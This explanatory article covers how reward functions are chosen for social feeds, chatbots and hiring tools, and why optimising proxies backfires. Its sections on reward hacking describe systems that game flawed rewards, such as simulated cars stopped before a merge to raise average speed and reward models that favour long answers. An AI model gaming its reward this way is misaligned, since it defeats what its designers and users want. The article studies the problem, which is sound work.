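# Choosing reward functions for deployed systems: engagement, polarisation and biased hiring predictions

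## What is a reward function in a deployed system?

A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, and designers build the system to maximise that score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each and shifts towards the actions that score well. Outside reinforcement learning, the term also fits the formula that orders posts in a social feed and the outcome that a hiring tool learns to predict, because in each case somebody has decided what counts as a high score.

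The intended outcome is what the designers, the users or the public want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. They may disagree about what it is. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Commercial reward functions consist largely of proxies, because the available data does not directly record whether a user found an evening's reading interesting or a new hire was a good colleague.

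### A feed, a chatbot and a résumé screener

People use Instagram's Explore section to discover new posts. According to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), the company wants people to see the content that is most interesting and relevant to them. Its system measures clicks, likes, requests to "see less" and similar actions, and Meta's engineers decide how much each one counts. These actions are engagement, which means anything a user does to an item, including commenting, sharing or spending time on it. Retention is whether users keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by counting daily or monthly active users. A prediction's name can obscure the gap between the proxy and the intended outcome. For example, Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists a prediction of "how likely you are to enjoy this post", and the signals behind it include likes, comments,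 reshares and time spent.

For a chatbot the intended outcome is broader. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that ChatGPT's goal is to help users explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. Log files don't show whether a conversation improved a user's decision, but companies can record ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta chose the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, but at Meta's scale that was enough. The researchers call the measure a practical proxy and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They also admit that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes".

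A résumé screener scores job applicants so that an employer can decide whom to interview. The employer wants good employees, and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes how that goal changes when hiring sales staff. An employer may value a personable manner but have no way to measure it. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the "good" employee becomes the person with the highest predicted sales. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of vendors' claims about automated pre-employment assessments, found that vendors generally leave clients to choose what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or length of stay.

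### The ranking formula of a feed

A feed has to put thousands of candidate posts in order within moments. On Explore, a light model first cuts the candidates down to about 100. A heavier model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user will click, like, ask to see less, and so on. The last step turns those probabilities into one score. Meta's name for the formula is the value model, and in general form it reads:

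score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions the model predicts

Unwelcome actions such as "see less" carry a negative weight. Meta describes the result as its "approximation of the value that each media brings to a user".

Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it, while for post B the chances are 0.04 for a like and 0.03 for a comment. Which post scores higher depends on the weights given to likes and comments.

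| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Post A comes first when the weights are equal, and post B comes first when a comment counts five times as much as a like. The order flips at a comment weight of 3, where both posts score 0.13. Somebody has changed only the comment weight between the two columns; the posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions are the same. Facebook made this kind of change on a very large scale in 2018, when it moved to what it called "meaningful social interactions".

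X, formerly Twitter, uses much the same formula. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X published the code behind its For You feed in January 2026. The version released that May (X, 2026) lists 15 predicted actions, including likes, replies, reposts and "dwell" (pausing on a post), with negative weights for blocking, muting or reporting. The description gives the formula but not the values of the weights. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the weights were missing from the code. Engineers changed them so often that they kept them in a separate file, which Twitter had to publish separately. Narayanan also observed that the 2023 formula seemed to leave out dwelling, so the list of actions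 that count has changed along with the weights.

A score only ranks posts relative to each other. Narayanan warns that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its reach, because reach depends on the posts competing for the same slot and on how users respond. The value model's ranking is also rarely final. Meta filters or demotes some posts afterwards because they may be harmful, and applies rules such as not showing the same author twice in a row.

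### Feedback as the reward of a chatbot

A language model starts out as a predictor of the next word in a text. To turn one into an assistant, developers need a reward for whole replies, and they usually build it from human judgements. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows the steps, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets them out. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, which the researchers used for a first round of training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written responses to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two responses matches the odds that a contractor prefers one to the other:

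P(contractor prefers response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a contractor is equally likely to prefer either one. When one response scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that a contractor would prefer it about 88% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No contractor rates these responses, so the reward is a prediction of what a contractor would have preferred.

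The InstructGPT researchers list several groups whose preferences shaped the model: the contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons; the researchers themselves, who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room; and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the training material. They add that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The researchers also changed the contractors' instructions between training and the final evaluation. During training, helpfulness to the user came first, but in the final evaluation contractors were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

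Later chatbots combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the set of reward signals and their weights shape the finished model's behaviour, and that the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users. Han and colleagues report their weights. Their baseline model had 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and zero on the predicted chance of a heart; two further versions kept the first two weights and raised the third to 0.1 and 0.3. This closely resembles a value model, except that the team trained on the three objectives as separate tasks with separate sets of prompts, whereas a feed adds up its terms for every post.

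### The target variable of a hiring tool

A hiring predictor's reward enters through its target variable, or label, rather than through ranking weights or trial and error. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Engineers collect the files of past employees, attach a label to each one, such as a supervisor's review score, and fit a model that estimates the label from the rest of the file. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome that human decision-makers care about but cannot observe, such as job performance, and Y for the label that the model predicts in its place, such as the review score. Accuracy tests compare predictions with Y, so even a perfect result doesn't show how well Y tracks Y*.

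This is supervised prediction, in which training rewards a model for matching labels already on file. If the label is sales, training does not raise sales. The employer tries to do that afterwards by interviewing the applicants with the highest predictions. In reinforcement learning, the system's own outputs are scored, and training changes the system to produce outputs that score better. Guerdan and colleagues limit their framework to prediction, partly because reinforcement learning involves sequences of decisions over time.

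Feeds combine features of supervised prediction and reinforcement learning. A supervised model estimates the chance of a click, and the system then maximises the score by showing the highest-scoring items first. But Meta can retrain the Explore models every hour on new data, and users can only click on what the feed has shown them, so earlier rankings affect the labels used in later training. Chatbot training also includes a supervised part, the reward model, within reinforcement learning.

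### Four ways to "maximise engagement"

People often say that a platform maximises engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) argue in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that such a statement can have four meanings, one for each level at which a metric can serve as an objective. Their paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants from industry and research, including staff of seven large platforms. In the table, an impression is one showing of one item to one user. A holdout is a group of users from whom the company withholds changes for months or years to measure the long-run effect.

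| Level | What it guides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | The direction of a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of impressions that break the rules |
| Holdout goal | The judgement of a team's work over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout | Change in impressions, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test | The decision to release a feature, after an experiment of one or two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
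| Ranking formula | The order of items on one user's screen | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

The claim that a platform optimises for engagement can be true of its ranking formula but false of its company goal, or the reverse. One platform might rank posts purely by predicted clicks and comments but cancel any launch that lowers the number of daily users, because its goal is retention. Another might give quality scores heavy weight in its formula while its managers pursue a yearly target for total comments. Real cases are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, but that most also put substantial weight on quality metrics, which implies that they give up some engagement, at least in the short run.

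The levels are only loosely connected. Meta can tune its weights automatically. Engineers choose a goal metric and limit how far other metrics may fall, and a search procedure then tests combinations of weights on live users, sometimes for more than a month. This becomes very hard when the goal is long-term retention, because experiments have to be so large and long that a company can test only a few of the possible sets of weights. Estimates from past data are cheaper and more precise, but they mix the effect of the weights with unrecorded differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best method, so a firm may know exactly what its top-level goal is and still have to guess which weights will achieve it.

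Chatbot developers face the same stack of objectives. Before a release, OpenAI runs a launch test, a small experiment with real users in which it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta used the predicted chance that a user would give a reply a heart as a reward in training, and Han and colleagues also recommend it as one of several checks before a release. They base their case for the heart on retention. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies to which a new user gave a heart was correlated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. The analysis included some controls for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day, but users who give hearts may still be the ones who already liked the product.

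### Revealed and stated preferences

Much of the disagreement about proxies is over which evidence of what people want deserves more trust. Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want, usually measured by engagement. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Platforms also collect stated preferences, by asking users about single posts with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few users see such a question, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer, and can then add the predictions to the value model as another weighted term. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

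Behavioural data is plentiful but hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where the like could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. Behavioural data also over-represents the small share of users who do most of the clicking. A survey can ask a random sample of users directly, but the answers are sparse, and the models that predict other users' answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several participants had also found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" draw significantly different answers, so a team that rewards survey answers must still choose which question to ask.

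## Why can optimising a good proxy make the real outcome worse?

People tend to comment on posts that interest them, and good salespeople tend to sell more. These links describe posts and employees already observed, and they may not hold once a system maximises comments or sales, because optimisation changes which posts people see, which applicants get jobs and how everyone involved behaves. Managers and economists studied this problem long before anyone built a recommender system.

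### Paying people for what is easy to measure

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating his 1975 article) describes a large insurance company that wanted its claims division to make accurate payments. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, while those who received too much often kept quiet. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Complaints did indicate errors, but mostly underpayments, so staff could avoid complaints by overpaying.

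Kerr attributes such results partly to managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards, and partly to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. For example, a university can count a professor's publications far more easily than it can judge their teaching. He also suspects that some organisations are hypocritical and may be getting the behaviour they want, whatever they claim. The same could be true of a company that talks about its users' well-being but rewards clicks. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. So a gap between the reward and the official goal doesn't by itself show that somebody made a mistake.

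Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* by modelling a worker who has several tasks. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. In the model, the teacher receives a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance, and decides how to divide the working day. If an hour takes the same effort whichever task it goes to, a teacher with a positive α spends every hour on the tested skills, because other work earns nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a job has no value without the unmeasured task, the best contract sets α to zero and pays a fixed wage.

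The answer changes if the tasks affect each other in other ways. Where the test measures basic skills without error, and the best plan includes some work on both tasks, the best rate is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on tested and untested skills, respectively. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one kind of skill makes further work on the other harder for the teacher. C₂₂ is the amount by which work on untested skills makes further work on those skills harder. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5, and if the ratio is 1, the best rate is zero. If preparing lessons on one kind of skill makes it easier to prepare lessons on the other, the ratio is negative. At −0.5 the best rate rises to 1.5, because paying for work on tested skills also encourages work on untested ones.

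The fixed wage works because the teachers in the model will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it among tasks. A ranking formula has no equivalent to this willingness, so if civility carries no weight in the score, civil posts rise only when they happen to score well on something else.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of mechanism that can cause this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They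 often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the goal plus a random error, so whoever picks the cases with the highest proxy also picks cases with lucky errors. Suppose an employer scores each applicant's true ability with some error, so that the score is the sum of the two, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top scorer among 10 applicants has a score about 2.2 above the mean and an ability about 1.1 above it. For the top scorer among 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The employer should expect a better employee from the larger pool, but also a score that overstates that employee's ability by more. A feed that picks a few posts from thousands of candidates will overestimate how interesting those posts are in the same way. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making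 agents, suggests that this type of failure is the easiest to overcome, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

The calculation assumed that very large errors are rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the proxy misses the goal by an enormous amount. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure does not help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. Comment counts may have such a tail. The count might misstate users' interest only slightly for most posts, but it can be hugely wrong for a post that attracts a furious pile-on, and a feed that searches thousands of posts for the most comments will select that post.

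In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule to too few observations, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Among ordinary posts, the ones that people pause on for longer may well be more interesting, but the posts with the longest pauses might be gruesome or just confusing. Sales may be a fair guide to good service among an employer's current staff, but an applicant who would sell three times as much as any of them might do it by bullying customers. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

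Causal failure happens when an intervention raises the proxy without affecting the goal. Interesting posts attract comments, but a larger comment box would increase comments without making any post more interesting. Employees who suit a job tend to stay in it, but hiring applicants with few other options may lengthen the average stay without finding people who suit the job. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for chatbots. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model can learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

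Adversarial failure requires other people with their own aims. Once publishers learn that comments count, they can end every post with a provocative question. Applicants who suspect that software will read their résumés can copy in keywords from the job advertisement. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant also cite the story, which they treat as possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people began breeding cobras.

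### When the reward leaves out something people value

In the simple model above, noise alone makes results disappointing but no worse than before. Leaving something out of the reward can do harm even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose a feed divides 10 units of attention between relevance, a, which the company measures, and civility, b, which it doesn't. The users' true utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either quality helps less than the one before. The company rewards only ln a.

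| Relevance (a) | Civility (b) | Proxy: ln a | True utility: ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

At the start relevance is scarce, so shifting attention towards it makes users better off. Moving a small amount from b to a adds utility at a rate of 1/a and removes it at a rate of 1/b, so users gain overall as long as a is smaller than b. Beyond (5, 5) they lose more than they gain, but the proxy measures only the gain. The proxy can never exceed ln 10 (about 2.30), while ln b falls without limit as civility approaches zero. A company that checked its users' welfare only during the move from (2, 8) to (5, 5) would conclude that the proxy worked well.

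Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. A constraint prevents all the attributes from rising at once, and the system keeps increasing its reward for as long as it can. Under two conditions, people's utility eventually falls below any given level. This holds for every optimisation algorithm and every choice of attributes in the reward, as long as at least one is missing.

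One condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. It helps if each attribute has diminishing returns and gets harder to improve as it rises. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, if moderators stop civility from dropping below 3, optimising the proxy can move the feed no further than (7, 3), where utility is 3.04. That is below the best possible value but above the starting value of 2.77. If the moderators only stop civility from dropping below 1, utility ends at 2.20, which leaves users worse off than they were before the optimisation.

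Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The feed begins with a chronological or random ranking, which they assume gives high diversity and well-being. When the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

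The feed and its numbers are made up. The theorem assumes that a system optimises a fixed reward to the limit, so we can't use it to predict how soon a real company would reach the point where further optimisation does harm, or whether its engineers would change the weights first. It also assumes that the attributes compete. If the most relevant posts were also the most civil, rewarding relevance would improve both, as with the teacher whose two kinds of lesson help each other.

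### Is any proxy unhackable?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked a stricter question, whether the true reward could ever fall when the proxy rises. They compare policies, which are rules for what the system does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable.

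Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer the two clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms higher than another set the owner prefers, so the proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

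The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The attic-only robot scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 1.9). Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists, though the designer still has to find it.

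Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. They also write that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that designers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system already in use. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable under it. The feed with a civility floor of 3 is acceptable under this definition, because (7, 3) is better for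 users than the starting point of (2, 8). It fails the stricter definition, because (7, 3) scores higher on the proxy than (5, 5) but lower on true utility. Most designers who replace an existing system probably care more about the comparison with the starting point.

### Experiments with stronger optimisers

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable systems do more damage with a flawed reward. In one simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a motorway, while simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption to traffic. Larger ones learned to stop their cars before the merge and leave them there. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered the stopped ones,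 no longer had to slow down. But the average journey took much longer because some passengers were stuck.

Pan and colleagues tested four flawed rewards for traffic. Three of them made journey times or smoothness worse as the neural networks grew: one used speed in place of journey time, one measured speed only near the merge, and one penalised lane changes too lightly. The fourth, which penalised acceleration too lightly, did not. The team ran similar tests on simulated pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, bringing the total to nine proxies. Five lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly. The researchers call these sudden drops phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted them. In most cases the proxy and the true reward correlated strongly, so a strong correlation did not guarantee that a proxy was safe.

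Four of the nine proxies included the right factors but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these lowered the true reward as the networks grew. Of the other five, which measured something different or covered only part of the system, four lowered it. Nine cases that the researchers built by hand are too few for a reliable rate, but they fit the idea that leaving a factor out is more dangerous than weighting it badly. A wrong weight can still do harm. In the Atari game, too light a penalty for jerky movement did not lower the true reward in larger networks, but longer training eventually did.

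For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* traced how the true score changes as optimisation continues. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the proxies. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when the model gives its possible answers the same probabilities as before training and grows as the probabilities move apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the formula they found for reinforcement learning, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

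R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. (This α is unrelated to the teacher's bonus.) If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. For any positive α and β, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The gain therefore rises and falls as in the relevance and civility example, although here the cause is errors in a learned reward.

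The 2024 paper found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. The formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

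*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of feedback to the picture. Its researchers generated comparisons with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. While K is the smaller term, further optimisation improves the model. Once log M is the smaller term, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly: if the relationship holds exactly, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12%. The new formula flattens out where the 2022 curve turns down, because it describes the best performance that a suitable procedure can reach with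 a given budget. A less careful procedure can still overshoot.

These curves may be a poor guide to systems that search for weaknesses in their own reward. The 2022 researchers thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the scaling laws might no longer hold once models could use them.

### When a proxy is safe enough

A designer can rarely prove that a proxy is unhackable, but it may still be good enough for a limited job, depending largely on how hard the system optimises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in a proxy do raise true utility if the reward contains the attributes that matter most at the current margin and the system doesn't reduce the others needlessly. In the feed example, relevance matters most at (2, 8), but civility matters most at (8, 2), where the old reward would make the outcome worse. An employer who uses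 a score to remove the weakest fifth of applicants also optimises it much less hard than a feed that shows the top ten of several thousand posts. One way to limit optimisation deliberately is regularisation, which penalises a system for moving far from its starting point.

Strong optimisation is less dangerous when raising the measured quantity doesn't sacrifice something else of value. Sales are a reasonable label for a hiring tool if satisfied customers buy more, but a risky one if staff can raise sales by misleading customers. Setting a strict minimum for the quality that the measure omits can also limit the damage, if someone measures that quality well enough to enforce the minimum.

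A proxy is also safer when the people who benefit from a high score can't easily fake one. Applicants can rewrite a résumé in an evening, but they would find it harder to fake a supervised work test. Judgements about whether a proxy is safe can go out of date as publishers and applicants learn what the system rewards and engineers adopt stronger models. The results above also assume that people's wants are fixed, so they don't cover systems that change what users want. Large social feeds are a hard case in every respect because they choose from thousands of posts, their scores omit much of what users value, and publishers have a strong incentive to work out which reactions bring an audience.

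## What happened when social platforms rewarded engagement?

Engagement is an attractive reward because platforms have far more data on it than on anything else users might want. Feeds ranked by predicted engagement also keep people on the platform longer than chronological feeds, which several companies have tested in experiments.

### The evidence that engagement ranking raises use

When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept about 1% of users on a chronological feed as a long-running holdout. Bandy and Lazovich (2022), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that these users had about 38% fewer impressions a day. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, known from leaked documents, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. Similar experiments in 2020 reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on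 Instagram, averaged over three months.

Neither Facebook test reported the number of daily active users. Cunningham, the workshop paper's lead author, estimates in an essay on engagement ranking that ranking typically increases daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% or more. Netflix's engineers reported in 2015 that changes that increased viewing time correlated strongly with better subscriber retention.

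The 38% in these comparisons is the effect of a whole ranking system, not of engagement alone. The ordinary feeds in the experiments used many other terms, including quality scores, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some filters and rules about variety. The experiments also measured effects only on the people reading the feed. Cunningham thinks the full effect on use is larger, because a user who comments less gives friends less reason to come back.

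In a leaked presentation from May 2018, a Facebook employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, report that the employee found the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", but thought it also made people less willing to share anything personal. Good ranking hides dull acquaintances' posts, the employee argued, so people accept friend requests more freely and then share less with the larger group. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Such an effect would be hard to detect in an experiment that changes one user's feed at a time, because it depends on how everyone else uses the site.

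Higher use is also weak evidence that people are better off. People may use a ranked feed more only because a chronological feed is a poor alternative, even if the ranked feed promotes many posts they regret reading.

### Engagement, quality and sensitive content

Cunningham explains the mixed record of engagement by looking at how five properties of a post vary together. Retentiveness is how much seeing the post adds to a user's long-run use of the platform, which nobody can observe directly. Engagement is the predicted chance of a click, comment or similar action. Quality is some objective standard, such as whether the headline is misleading. Sensitivity covers nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Preference is the user's answer to a survey question about the post. His matrix gives the sign of each relationship:

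| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retentiveness | + | + | 0 | + |
| Engagement | | − | + | + |
| Quality | | | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | | | | + |

Engagement and quality both go with retention, but they go against each other. Cunningham derives the best prediction of retentiveness, r, from engagement, e, and quality, q, on the assumption that all three follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

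r = [(ρₑ − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρₑ) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρₑ and ρ_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with retentiveness, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3. The formula gives engagement a weight of 0.36 and quality a weight of 0.21, although quality on its own is a weak predictor of retentiveness. Posts one standard deviation above average on engagement alone are, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above the mean in retentiveness and 0.30 below it in quality. Posts equally far above average on the combined score are 0.36 above the mean in retentiveness and 0.28 above it in quality. With these invented figures, a company that cared only about retention would want to reward quality too, although in practice the benefit may take months to appear.

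Cunningham argues that engaging posts are worse because engagement records an immediate reaction. That reaction is enough to judge a joke, but a reader can't judge a factual claim by how intriguing it sounds. He compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. Dishonest publishers also have an advantage, because they can pick the most clickable of all possible headlines, while honest publishers pick only from true ones. As a result, false headlines crowd the top of the ranking.

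The public evidence mostly links high engagement to low quality. BuzzFeed found that half of the Facebook posts with the most engagement about the 2016 American election were misinformation. A leaked 2019 analysis by Jeff Allen, then at Facebook, found higher predicted engagement for posts that scored low on the company's own quality scale. Cunningham warns, however, that such correlations can be an artefact of ranking. If a feed demotes low-quality posts, users see only the low-quality posts that are engaging enough to overcome the penalty, so engagement and quality will look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the full pool of posts.

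However, in a 2020 experiment, chronological feeds raised the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In a Twitter experiment, the group with chronological feeds saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. The ranking formulas in both experiments included terms for quality, so these results can't show what ranking by engagement alone would have done.

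A company can remove clickbait out of self-interest, because it eventually drives users away. Sensitive posts, however, often attract engagement, and Cunningham writes that demoting them often hurts retention. That would make the relationship between sensitive content and retention positive, where his matrix has a zero. Users also tend to rate such posts fairly well in surveys. Platforms demote them anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because of advertisers, regulators and the press. Cunningham offers little public data for the retention claim, and he doubts the one academic experiment he cites. If he is right, switching the goal from engagement to retention would help against clickbait but do little about sensitive posts such as abuse.

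### Users who consume more than they want

Engagement and retention both measure behaviour, and people sometimes do things they don't want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather have it out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

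Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 automatically continues to the next with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

System 2 gets an average value v from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing elsewhere. Once system 2 has had enough, it gains nothing further and pays W for each extra item until system 1 lets go. Adding the two phases together gives:

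expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, the formulas give the following results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
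| Moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

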